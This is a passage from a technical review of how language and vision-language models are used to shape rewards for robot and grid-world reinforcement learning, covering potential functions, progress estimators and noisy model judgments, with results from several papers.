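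Some of the agents used a discount factor of 0.8, which heavily penalizes small improvements. When Φ = 2, a step that raises it to 2.4 gives a shaping reward of −0.08, while standing still gives −0.4, so the better action still gets the higher reward.

### Results on robot arms, and a look at the code

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten Meta-World tasks and five from ManiSkill, another set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each. They compared it with ELLM, the expert-written rewards that come with the tasks, and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model writes the whole reward function. PRM4RL learned faster and performed better by the end of training on nearly all of the tasks. On two of the hardest, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL came close to 100% success, while none of the other methods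 got above 15%.

The comparison with ELLM is loose because ELLM was not designed for robot arms. Zhang, Gao and colleagues rebuilt it with their own subtask texts, their own Ψ, and a reward for each finished subtask. The rebuilt version is in effect PRM4RL without the fractions, so the comparison is a useful test of whether the fractions mattered, and they did.

They also removed parts of their own method on the Meta-World tasks. Agents without the subtask vector learned more slowly, but still did better than agents trained with Text2Reward. Agents that kept the vector but used the expert reward instead of the potential did about as well as agents with the expert reward alone, so most of the gain came from the potential. The vector mattered more for transfer. An agent trained to open a tap lost less of its skill on new tasks, such as closing a drawer, when it had the vector.

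In a third version, the agent received Φ itself as the reward at each step. Its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its total reward kept climbing. The agent that stays in the doorway in the key task has the same problem.

The one generated function that the paper prints shows how this can happen. It is for picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, and there is something wrong in each of its four stages:

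- While the gripper approaches, the code divides its distance from the object by its distance from the place where the object started. Until the object moves, these are the same, so the fraction stays at zero however close the gripper gets.
- During the grasp, the code measures the height of the gripper, which goes up whether or not the gripper is holding anything.
- On the way to the goal, the code divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has already travelled. If the object has risen 1 cm and is 20 cm from the goal, the fraction is 1 − 20, and Φ drops from a little over 1 to −17.
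- Once the task is complete, Φ is 1, although the previous stage can reach almost 3. The prompt mentions that completed progress "can be set to '1'", which the model may have taken too literally.

An agent that receives this Φ directly as its reward earns up to about 2.7 per step for holding the object just short of the goal, and 1 for putting it there. If the other generated functions end with a similar line, that alone would explain the falling success rate.

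The same code does far less damage when used as a potential. The agent loses about 18 in reward when it first lifts the object and regains it as the object nears the goal, so the total over the whole attempt hardly changes. Still, a penalty that large on the crucial step can't be good for learning. If this code produced the published curve for the task, the agent learned in spite of it, and the success bonus and the subtask vector must have been responsible for much of the learning. All four mistakes are visible in about twenty lines, which is a reason to read generated code before training on it.

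### Paying for rare states instead of good ones

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same kind of code but requires less of it. In its method, ProgressCounts, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) receives the simulator's list of variables, a one-sentence task description and a few helper functions for distance and rotation. The model writes a function that returns one or two measures of progress, and specifies whether each should go up or down. For a task in which two robot hands swing a cup, the measures are the hands' average distance from the handles and the error in the cup's angle.

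A fixed program then cuts each measure into intervals, 20 for the first subtask and 1,000 for the second, so that every state of the simulator falls into one of about a thousand groups. During training the program counts visits to each group, and the agent gets a bonus proportional to

1/√(number of visits to the group so far)

on top of the sparse task reward. The hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first did, and the ten-thousandth a hundredth.

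This heuristic rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. Unlike a potential, it gives no reward for progress itself and no penalty for going back. If the agent has rarely seen the cup upside down, turning it over earns a large bonus for a while. No theorem guarantees that the optimal policy is preserved during that time, but the bonus shrinks as the counts grow, so repeating a loop earns less each time. The model doesn't have to decide how much a grip is worth compared with a rotation, and it can even be wrong about which direction is progress, as long as its measures distinguish the states that matter for the task.

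Sarukkai and colleagues tested ProgressCounts on Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of 20 tasks for two simulated robot hands, such as throwing an object from one to the other or taking the cap off a bottle. They report that its agents succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, 13% above the benchmark's expert-written rewards. Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing how the agents did, averages about 56%. ProgressCounts matched or beat Eureka on 13 of the 20 tasks, but the gap was sometimes large in either direction. ProgressCounts succeeded 94% of the time at removing a bottle cap, against 32% for Eureka, and 22% of the time at lifting a pot, against 70%.

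The larger claim is that ProgressCounts needs less training than Eureka. Eureka trains agents on 80 candidate reward functions per task and keeps the best, while ProgressCounts does the same with four, a twentyfold saving. The saving in simulator steps is fivefold, since ProgressCounts uses four runs of 100 million steps, and Sarukkai and colleagues give Eureka's total as two billion. When they lengthened each run to two billion steps on the hardest throwing task, where every other method had stayed near zero, the best of four agents succeeded 55% of the time.

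Sarukkai and colleagues ran two comparisons to see which part of the method mattered. Forming the groups with a generic hashing method instead of the progress code gave an average of 0.34, and using the progress measures directly as the reward gave 0.45. The full method averaged 0.59, but it had five training runs per task, while each comparison had one. Three tasks account for almost all of the gap between the direct reward and the full method: opening a door outward (0.31 against 0.99), moving a kettle (0 against 0.83) and the bottle cap (0.04 against 0.94). The direct reward did slightly better on several others, including two of the throwing tasks. So progress as a direct reward usually works in these tasks but sometimes fails completely. Sarukkai and colleagues didn't try using the same functions as potentials.

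### How the code goes wrong

Their two examples of failed code are instructive because the mistakes are so ordinary. Without the helper functions in the prompt, the model wrote a progress measure for catching an object that included the object's speed, presumably because a soft catch is a slow one. The agent spent its time exploring different speeds, and its success rate went from 0.76 to 0. (Two other tasks were hardly affected.)

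In the other case, the model chose the intervals itself. For the cup, it wrote three yes-or-no tests, one for each hand and one for the angle, and multiplied them together. The result is 1,000 if all three hold and 0 otherwise, which gives two groups instead of a thousand, so the agent has nothing new to explore until it has almost finished the task. The model also required an angle within 0.1 radians, although the task accepts 0.785. Success fell from 0.97 to 0. The model identified what mattered in the task but guessed the numbers badly, which is why the fixed program sets the intervals.

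In grid worlds, the helper functions can supply much of what the model would otherwise have to write. For MiniGrid mazes, Sarukkai and colleagues gave the model a function that finds the shortest path around walls, and for one family of mazes the task description said the model could ignore the key. With that help, a strong exploration method reached its target score in the hardest maze after 29 million steps, compared with 72 million with its usual measure of novelty. Some of the knowledge behind this saving came from the people who wrote the helper functions.

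A language model could also repair a faulty reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a method that works out why a generated reward function failed and sends the model a targeted report. The method aims to fix the function in a few queries, whereas Eureka searches through many candidates. The paper covers direct rewards, mostly on MiniGrid tasks.

### One set of answers for several tasks

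Every plan and function described so far serves one task. In their 2024 work on background knowledge, Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted potentials that they could extract once per environment and reuse across tasks, so they didn't tell the model what the task was. They showed it captions of recorded behaviour and asked it to judge what is generally sensible in that environment, such as not walking into walls.

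Their three variants differ in what the model gives back:

- In BK-Code, the model writes a function of the current observation and the last five steps. Over 20 rounds, it sees what the function returns on sample behaviour and revises it.
- In BK-Pref, the model says which of two five-step stretches of behaviour it prefers, and a small network learns a potential from the answers.
- In BK-Goal, the model suggests goals for each recorded stretch, which go into a library. During training, a program captions the agent's recent steps and looks up the three most similar entries. Φ is the highest similarity between the recent steps and any of the goals found there.

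The time needed is modest in each case. The times are for one training task on a large map, where RND, a well-known exploration method, took 13.2 hours.

| Variant | Calls to the model | Price with GPT-4 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BK-Code | 50 | $18 | 6.6 hours |
| BK-Pref | 2,000 | $90 | 6.7 hours |
| BK-Goal | 500 | $54 | 25.4 hours |

BK-Goal is slow because it has to process text at every training step. It also needs a program that can caption any state the agent reaches, while the other two methods need captions only for the recorded data.

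The main test was a set of MiniGrid tasks in which the agent has to walk to a particular object, such as a red ball, on maps of 20 to 30 squares a side. The recorded data contained no task with a key or anything purple as the target. All three potentials still sped up learning when the target was a key or a purple object, and mostly beat four exploration methods. They also helped in new types of task, where the agent had to visit two objects in order or pick one up. The exploration methods hardly ever solved the two-object tasks. BK-Code was the least stable of the three potentials on these tasks.

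A potential that doesn't know the goal can hardly guide the agent towards it, so the benefit must come from something more general. Perhaps the agent learns sooner to move around purposefully and approach objects, which would help with almost any task on a large, mostly empty map. Such a potential might do little for a task with a long chain of steps, though BK-Pref and BK-Goal did help with tasks like making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft. BK-Code doesn't work in Crafter because the game supplies images.

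The recorded data in Crafter came from an agent that was trying to earn the game's own score, which rewards these same achievements, so the potentials drew on some information about the tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues also had to train an exploration agent for five million steps to produce the recording, and then compared methods on later tasks after only two million steps. The approach is worthwhile if the same environment has many tasks, which is what they had in mind.

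BK-Code was the variant most sensitive to the choice of model. Its performance dropped the most when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, and the small open model Llama 2 7B couldn't write valid functions at all. Llama could still state preferences and suggest goals, and the potentials made from these were only slightly worse than GPT-4's. Current small models write far better code, so this gap has probably narrowed.

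Müller and Kudenko criticise the framework for relying on hand-made captions, which Zhang, Li and colleagues borrowed from earlier projects. The potentials also depend on the recorded behaviour, because the model can only comment on what was recorded. With recordings of a random agent, the potentials still worked well for walking to objects in MiniGrid but were less useful for making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter, probably because a random agent seldom does anything that leads towards one.

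## How can a model judge states while the agent learns?

A researcher can collect the states the agent reaches during training and ask the model to judge them, rather than consulting the model only beforehand.

### Describing the state or showing it

A language model depends on a program that captions the state, and some states are hard to put into words. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives cloth and rope as examples. A half-folded cloth has many points whose positions matter, and no short sentence captures them. The program also needs those positions, which are available in a simulator but usually not in a real kitchen. *Reward-Zero* (2026) keeps the captions but has a language model expand terse ones, such as "robot arm near cup", into detailed descriptions. Its potential is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the caption and the goal, a number from −1 to 1 that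 measures how closely they match.

A vision-language model can judge states from a camera image and a sentence such as "Open a drawer", but researchers still prepared these inputs. Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in the Meta-World images so that the model would focus on the object. Müller and Kudenko (2026) removed coloured markers from the scene and explained in the goal description that the light switch was on a panel above the stove. In both projects, only the scorer used images. The agent received the state as numbers, 18 of them in Müller and Kudenko's Meta-World tasks.

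### A number or a comparison

A model can score how close an image is to the goal, from 0 to 1, or choose which of two images better achieves it. Wang and colleagues used scoring as a baseline, and choosing between images led to better agents on all seven of their tasks. For the task of opening a drawer, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout, probably because the model had scored most images 0 and the network trained on those scores learned to output 0 for everything.

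Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that models usually compare states more reliably than they score them. But *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that absolute ratings make better use of a model's feedback than comparisons do. Wang and colleagues used Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, which are now old models, so their result may be a poor guide to how well a current model can score an image.

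*TOPReward* (2026) asks a model whether the video shows the task completed and uses the probability the model gives to the answer "true", rather than having it write a score. A model may understand a video well and still be bad at writing a well-calibrated number.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison only covers two images, but the agent needs a value for every state. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. A small neural network r gives each image a score, and the scores determine how likely it is that image A beats image B:

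P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The network trains on the preference labels by minimizing

loss = −log P(the preferred image wins)

averaged over the labelled pairs. Suppose r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, so that P(A beats B) = 0.73. If the vision-language model preferred A, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If it preferred B, the loss is 1.31 and training pulls them together more strongly. After many pairs, the images that tend to win have high scores, and the network can also score images that the vision-language model never saw.

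Adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The gap between two scores also doesn't measure how much closer one state is to the goal. If the labels favour A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether A is one step closer to the goal than B or fifty steps closer.

### RL-VLM-F: the score as the reward

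In RL-VLM-F, the learned score is the agent's only reward, so the environment doesn't have to report success. The agent starts with an untrained policy and an untrained scorer, and a program saves images of what it does. At regular intervals, the program picks random pairs of images and prompts a vision-language model twice about each pair. It first requests a description of how well each image meets the goal. It then includes that description in a second prompt and requests a label: 0 if the first image better meets the goal, 1 if the second does, or −1 if there is no difference. The program discards pairs labeled −1. After the scorer trains on the new labels, the program recalculates the reward of every stored step, and SAC continues training the policy.

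Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on balancing a pole, three Meta-World tasks, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water, with the same prompt template throughout. It beat every other method that used only a goal description and images. One of these, which used CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a text, solved only the pole task. On six of the seven tasks, RL-VLM-F did at least as well as agents whose comparisons came from the benchmark's own reward function. It outperformed them at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark's function also rewards grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

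However, the learned reward was noisy. It rose and fell many times during an expert's successful attempt, when it should have climbed steadily. An agent that receives this reward directly can settle on one of the false peaks.

### VLM-PBRS: the score as a potential

Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, keeps most of this loop but requires a sparse reward from the environment and turns the score into a potential:

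Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), and 0 when the episode ends

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so the step into the goal earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, even if the scorer gives the goal a very low score and the previous state a very high one.

Training goes as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without shaping, and the program stores the images.
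2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images and queries the vision-language model once about each. A single prompt asks what the images have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which is better.
3. The scorer trains on the labels collected so far.
4. The program recomputes the shaping reward of every stored step with the new Φ.
5. SAC continues training on the stored steps and collects new ones.

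Suppose the agent moves from a state with r = 0 to one with r = 0.5. Φ rises from 0.45 to 0.56, and with γ = 0.99 the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.56 − 0.45, or about 0.10. If the agent had stayed in the first state, the shaping reward would have been −0.0045.

Step 4 matters because SAC reuses old experience. Without this step, the stored rewards would come from many versions of Φ and would no longer cancel. Recomputing the rewards doesn't update the agent's Q estimates, though, and every change to Φ shifts the target the agent is learning. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that this may slow convergence.

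A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 queries. Collecting five labels at a time gave the worst results, and results differed little among 10, 20 and 40. The experiments used Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with many objects irrelevant to the task. Both models are small enough to run on one graphics card.

### How well VLM-PBRS worked

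Müller and Kudenko trained SAC agents on four Meta-World tasks and three kitchen tasks, with five runs per method. They compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse reward alone, an expert-written dense reward, and RL-VLM-F. The RL-VLM-F agents also received the sparse reward, and their labels came from the same single-query prompt as those for VLM-PBRS. This setup cleanly compares a potential with a direct reward, but it does not test RL-VLM-F as published, which used larger models and two queries per pair.

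They measured the discounted return on the original sparse reward, which is 1 for every step that the object spends in its goal position.

| Task | VLM-PBRS against the sparse reward | RL-VLM-F plus the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Faster | Settled on worse policies |
| Open a window | Faster | Improved about as much as VLM-PBRS |
| Open a microwave | Faster | Improved about as much as VLM-PBRS |
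| Turn a stove knob | Faster | Settled on worse policies |
| Flip a light switch | Faster | Settled on worse policies |
| Open a drawer | Slightly better | Fell below the sparse reward |
| Open a door | Slightly better | Fell below the sparse reward |

On the button task, VLM-PBRS also reached the best policy sooner than the expert reward, even though the expert reward used information the agent couldn't otherwise get. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the expert reward not being potential-based, which means it can lead to a worse policy. In the kitchen, VLM-PBRS learned more slowly and less reliably than in Meta-World.

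The sparse baseline's results depend heavily on luck. Runs that happened to reach the goal learned quickly, while many others never scored, so an average over five runs is a rough measure. For the drawer and the door, the model's labels were no better than guessing, so the small gains are very unlikely to come from its knowledge of these objects and may just reflect more varied exploration.

RL-VLM-F probably failed more because of poor exploration than because it changed the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko list a sigmoid output for both scorers, so RL-VLM-F can add at most 1 to the reward per step. An agent resting in the goal position earns 1 plus the score for that position, which is at least as much as it could earn by resting anywhere else. The agents that did badly had probably found a high-scoring place and had no strong reason to leave, like the agent that stays in the doorway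 in the key task.

### A potential for a football team

CLIP did poorly as a direct reward, but it takes little enough compute to run at every step. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a potential for a simulated football team. A program draws the current state of the match, and Φ is the cosine similarity between the picture and an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". Φ is 0 at the end of the match. This shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

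Every 50 rounds of training, a larger vision-language model receives a replay of the last match and picks the next instruction from a prepared list.

The team of 11 played a scripted opponent in matches of up to 3,000 steps, for about 28 million steps in total. The game gave a reward only for goals. Against an easy opponent, the team had the highest win rate by the end, but MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and two other methods learned faster. Against a hard opponent, it won far more often than the other methods, which stopped improving after about 15 million steps. Their players had learned to let one player dribble towards the goal while the rest wandered to the edge of the pitch. One of these other methods also used a potential, based on how dangerous each position of the ball was in data from the 2018 World Cup.

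Ma and colleagues present this as a way to make agents play according to human common sense. Agents with a fixed attacking instruction shot more, and agents with a dribbling instruction passed more. But a potential can't make good formation more rewarding, so the instructions must have affected which strategies the agents found during training. With enough training, the differences in style might disappear.

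### Estimating a robot's progress from video

RL-VLM-F and VLM-PBRS train a new scorer for each task. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained general models that estimate from video how much of any given task a robot has completed. Most start from a vision-language model and use time as the label, so a frame halfway through a successful demonstration is labeled 50% progress.

A video can distinguish stages of a task that look alike in a single image. For example, a robot that has to pick up several objects looks much the same during the first pick as during the second, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues note in their survey. But a potential based on video depends on the past, so the two conditions on LEARN's potential, about the end of the episode and what the agent can see, apply here too.

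*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses its own estimator of task progress as a potential. The estimator compares an earlier image with a later one and returns the share of the remaining task that the robot has completed, or the share of the earlier progress that it has lost. For example, a robot that goes from 40% to 70% done has completed half of what remained. The estimator was trained on about 3,400 hours of video and needs one demonstration of each new task.

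Tan and colleagues counted the attempts each agent needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate. On ten simulated tasks, agents with the potential needed 395 attempts, compared with 560 for agents with a sparse reward, and their final success rates were about the same (81.0% compared with 79.9%). On eight real-robot tasks, agents with the potential needed 150 attempts, compared with 183, and their final success rate was 95.2%, compared with 68.0%. The reduction in attempts on real robots understates the benefit, because 80% of 95.2% is a higher success rate to reach than 80% of 68.0%.

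On the real robots, the policy guarantee is weaker than the formula implies because the success reward also comes from the estimator, which counts a task as complete when it estimates progress at 95% or more. Shaping therefore preserves the policies that are best according to the estimator, whether or not they put the plug in the socket.

### Why the discount factor matters

Some robot researchers reward the plain change in progress, P(s′) − P(s), and leave out γ. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) does this and describes it as treating progress as a potential. *Grana* adds up discounted plain differences over short sequences of actions to label recorded data for offline learning. The plain difference can be split into two parts:

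P(s′) − P(s) = [γP(s′) − P(s)] + (1 − γ)P(s′)

The first part is potential-based shaping. The second is a small direct reward for being in a state with high progress. With γ = 0.99, this reward is only 0.01P per step, but its discounted total is P for an agent that stays in that state forever.

Suppose a robot is holding a plug in front of a socket, a state with P = 0.9. If it tries to insert the plug, it has a 40% chance of succeeding and getting a reward of 1, and a 60% chance of dropping the plug for good, which leaves it in a state with P = 0.

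| Reward | Try | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Plus plain difference | −0.1 | 0 |

With potential-based shaping, trying is still better than waiting by 0.4, but with the plain difference, the robot does better by holding on to the plug. When Tan and colleagues removed the potential form on three real tasks, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% because the agents reached a fairly good state and stayed there.

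The end of the episode can cause a similar problem. *AtomicRL* (2026) builds its potential from the number of the current subtask and the progress within it, and includes the discount factor γ in the shaping reward. But on the last step it sets the shaping reward to zero, when it should set the potential to zero. This leaves an extra term in the return, so the agent can gain by stopping in a promising position. The size of this effect varies because the shaping weight changes gradually over training.

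### Learning from drops and stalls

Elapsed time is a poor label for progress when an attempt goes wrong, because it keeps increasing after the robot drops the cup. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds recordings with drops, stalls and recoveries, labeled only to show that progress is lower after the drop than before it. The estimator's output serves as the potential in a shaping reward that includes the discount factor γ, and the potential is set to zero at the end of the episode.

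They tested it on 40 simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, on top of an already trained robot policy. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, after the same number of training steps.

| Added signal | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward) | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
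| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

On two of the four sets of tasks, the older estimators were no better than the sparse reward alone. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues continued training an estimator on comparisons alone, and its outputs within an attempt spanned only 0.002 on average. This version ordered states better than the others, but its shaping rewards were too small to guide the agent. Comparisons don't fix a scale, so the time labels had to provide one.

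After 30 minutes of training on real robots, agents with Event2Reward succeeded at 60.0% of precise insertions, such as pushing in a plug, compared with 23.3% for agents with the sparse reward. On three easier tasks, the success rates were 90.0% and 66.7%. These rates come from three runs per task. In a single further run of each method on the plug, the agent reached ten successes in a row about three times as fast with Event2Reward, in 15 minutes instead of about 45.

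### Estimators as direct rewards

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained their estimator on more than a million recorded attempts, including failures, and used it as a direct reward. According to *CriticHack* (2026), the reward at each step is the estimated progress minus 1. When the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, the agent gets 0 for that step and the episode ends. An agent that waits at 90% progress therefore loses 0.1 per step until it finishes. *StructRL* (2026), which uses the same kind of reward as a baseline, notes that an agent can't earn more by dragging out a failed attempt. This reward fixes the waiting problem without a potential, but it also gives the agent a reason to trigger the success detector by any means.

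On two simulated tasks, agents using Robometer needed a half to a quarter as many steps to learn as agents with a sparse reward. On a real robot, they raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while agents using *RoboReward* (2026), an estimator that scores attempts from 1 to 5, reached 55%. That test did not include a sparse reward for comparison. Nie and colleagues did compare the two on a real robot. After 30 minutes, agents using Robometer had success rates of 37.8% on the insertions and 81.7% on the easier tasks, higher than with the sparse reward on both.

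*SOLE-R1* (2026) uses a video-language model's progress estimate as the only reward. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) trains two networks on the same preference labels, one to score the current image and one to judge the change since an earlier image. *RARM* (2026) compares the robot's recent frames with a reference video and gives a reward only when the comparison shows with confidence that the robot has progressed further than before. The robot gets no penalty for going back and no reward for repeating a step, so it can't gain reward by looping.

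## How are inconsistent judgments turned into a potential function?

Potential-based shaping needs a function Φ that assigns one value to each state. A language model may score the same state differently each time because it usually picks its words partly at random. For example, a program that twice requests a score for the agent holding the key may get 0.3 and then 0.4. How much harm this does depends on how the program uses the two scores.

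### One answer or two

If the program stores the first answer for each state and reuses it, the stored answers form a potential function. The extra rewards cancel as before, even if the answers are bad guesses. In the key task, if the stored value for the key is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the agent earns extra rewards of 0.36 for picking it up and 0.14 for opening the door, and the direct route still has a return of 0.81.

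A program that queries the model afresh every time is in a different position. It needs two scores for each state on the route, one when the agent arrives and one when it leaves, and the two may differ. Let each answer be the model's average score for the state plus a random error with mean zero, ε′ on arrival and ε on departure. The shaping reward becomes

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γε′ − ε

The errors average to zero, so every policy keeps its expected return and the optimal policy stays optimal, but the agent learns from noisier rewards. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the noise on each step has standard deviation σ√(1 + γ²). For σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 that is about 0.13, about half the rewards of 0.27 and 0.24 that the agent should get for the key and the door. The noise matters more when the potential rises in smaller steps. If one step of progress is worth 0.03, the agent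 must repeat it about twenty times before the error in its average reward is as small as the reward.

The program can easily avoid most of this noise by saving the score it gets when the agent enters a state and subtracting that same score when the agent leaves. The errors then cancel along with the scores, except for the error in the first state's score, which the agent can't influence. This also halves the number of queries.

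Devlin and Kudenko tested an extreme version of this. Their agent walked through a maze for a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Whenever it entered a square, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50, and it subtracted the same number when the agent left. In a second version, the random potentials tended to be higher the further the square was from the goal. Although the potentials carried no useful information and never converged, over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes agents in both versions still learned the 41-step shortest route, but more slowly than agents without shaping.

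### When "after" scores higher than "before"

Random errors in a state's scores average out, but a systematic difference between its scores as the newer and the older of two states does not. Suppose a state scores higher by b, on average, when it is the newer one. This could happen if the model scores a "before" and an "after" picture in the same prompt. Models can favour an option for its position alone. One of the small models in Müller and Kudenko's experiments mostly preferred whichever image came second.

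Every step then has an extra reward of γb, and a loop no longer sums to zero. In the key task, the program sets the goal's potential to 0, so the bonus is missing only from the last step. With b = 0.12 and γ = 0.9, the bonus is 0.108 per step:

- Wandering forever earns 0.108 + 0.9 × 0.108 + …, or 0.108/0.1 = 1.08.
- Finishing directly earns 0.81 + 0.108 × (1 + 0.9), or 1.02.

The best policy is now to wander. Wandering becomes the better policy once b exceeds 0.11, which is a large bias, but the threshold shrinks quickly as γ rises. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.01, or one point on a scale of a hundred, which is too small to notice by reading a sample of answers. A bias in the other direction acts as a small penalty on every step, which is harmless in the key task but could teach an agent to fail on purpose in a task where failing ends the episode.

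Averaging ten answers doesn't reduce this bias, because all ten share it. The fix is to keep a state's score from depending on its role, for instance by scoring states one at a time with the same prompt.

### Getting one number per state

Caching, which means storing each answer and looking it up later, suits small grid worlds where the same states recur. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the answer stored when it enters a state would be reused only when it leaves that state.

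For such tasks, the usual approach is to train a small network on the model's answers, as RL-VLM-F and VLM-PBRS do. The trained network gives a state the same score each time, so inconsistent labels become errors in a fixed potential. The theorem still holds despite such errors.

Another option is to average n independent answers, which reduces the error by a factor of √n. Ten answers per score would cut the noise in the example from 0.13 to 0.04. This wastes queries if the model nearly always gives the same answer. A more efficient program requests two answers and requests more only if they conflict. If the answers still conflict after several attempts, the model probably has no useful information about that state, and the shaping reward there should be close to zero.

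### Asking the same question several times

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. They took random pairs of consecutive states from the environment, described them in words, and asked a language model whether the transition from the first state to the second was a good one. The prompt also explained the task and gave a worked example. A "yes" ranked the second state higher and a "no" ranked the first higher. A small network then learned a score for each state from the answers, using the Bradley-Terry model.

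When the program repeats a question, the answers may split. Let c be the share of answers that prefer state A to state B, and let p be the probability that the network's scores give to A winning. The training loss for the pair is

loss = −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest when p = c, so for a pair considered on its own, the gap between the two scores is ln(c/(1 − c)). If nine answers in ten prefer A, the gap is 2.2. If the answers are evenly split, the gap is zero. Lin and colleagues prove this case, showing that training pushes the two scores towards the same value as the share approaches one half. An agent that moves between A and B then gets no reward in either direction.

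Lin and colleagues plotted the learned scores for a grid world with two locked doors. With fully consistent rankings, the scores rose smoothly from the first room to the last. When they made the rankings random for one block of squares, the scores went flat there and kept their slope everywhere else. When all the rankings were random, the scores were flat across the whole grid.

This construction also removes the bias towards "after". A model that leans towards "yes" will output "yes" for both the move from A to B and the move back. If each "yes" were a reward, an agent could collect rewards by moving back and forth. But the network has only one score for A and one for B, so it cannot match both answers, and the best fit gives A and B equal scores.

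The proof does not cover a model that is consistently wrong. If all ten answers prefer the worse state, the gap is large and favors that state. Lin and colleagues treat inconsistency as an approximation of error, which is reasonable when errors are random but not when the model systematically misinterprets the task. A smaller problem is that when the answers are unanimous (c = 1), the formula has no finite solution. The gap then keeps growing throughout training, so its size depends partly on when training stops. Lin and colleagues set the training schedule by hand for each environment.

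### Results in grids and simulated robots

The experiments used GPT-4 and two open models, Mixtral and Llama 3, the latter in 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. In three grid worlds, the agent had to reach a green square by passing through zero, one, or two locked doors. The other three tasks were in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Scorers trained on 2,500 to 6,000 pairs in the grid worlds and 1,000 pairs in each MuJoCo task. The agents trained with PPO, with five runs per method.

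Lin and colleagues compared two rewards based on the same scorer. The first was the score of the agent's current state, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second was the difference between the current score and the previous one. A third group of agents used the environment's own reward.

In the grids, agents rewarded with score differences learned fastest and finished highest when GPT-4 or the larger Llama gave a single answer per pair. With Mixtral or the smaller Llama, every method failed wherever there was a locked door. In MuJoCo the gaps between methods were small, and Lin and colleagues call them insignificant. But in Hopper, where a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, agents using Mixtral or the smaller Llama did better with the score as a direct reward than with score differences. The prompt had told the models to compare the robot's speed, and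 Lin and colleagues suspect that the weaker models simply rewarded going faster. Repeating the question wouldn't have corrected such a consistent error.

They tested repetition in two ways. The first test used no language model. They took correct rankings for the grid with two locked doors, randomly flipped some so that 60% to 90% were right, and produced up to ten such copies to imitate repeated queries. At 60% accuracy, the agents' average return was 0 with one copy and almost optimal with ten.

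The result is striking, but the set-up was highly favourable because the errors in each copy were independent. With ten independent answers that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right for 63% of pairs, tied for 20% and wrong for 17%, and the network averages out much of the remaining error by fitting thousands of pairs at once. A real model tends to repeat its mistakes when given the same prompt, and if all ten copies had identical errors, the other nine would add nothing to the first. The result also rests on only three training runs per setting.

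The second test used real answers from Mixtral, the least consistent of the four models, in two grids and two MuJoCo tasks. Agents rewarded with differences learned faster with five answers per pair than with one, and had the highest returns on all four tasks. The gain was largest in the grid with one locked door. This is better evidence that repetition helps than the synthetic test, though it leaves out that test's two-door grid. Five answers per pair also require five times as many queries, and the comparison doesn't show whether using those queries on new pairs would have worked as well.

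*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extends the method to teams. The model ranks each pair of states once from each agent's point of view, so each agent gets a reward for its own part in a joint task, such as clearing rubble to reach a victim. Lin reports faster learning and higher returns than common baselines, again from three runs per method.

### A reward made only of score differences

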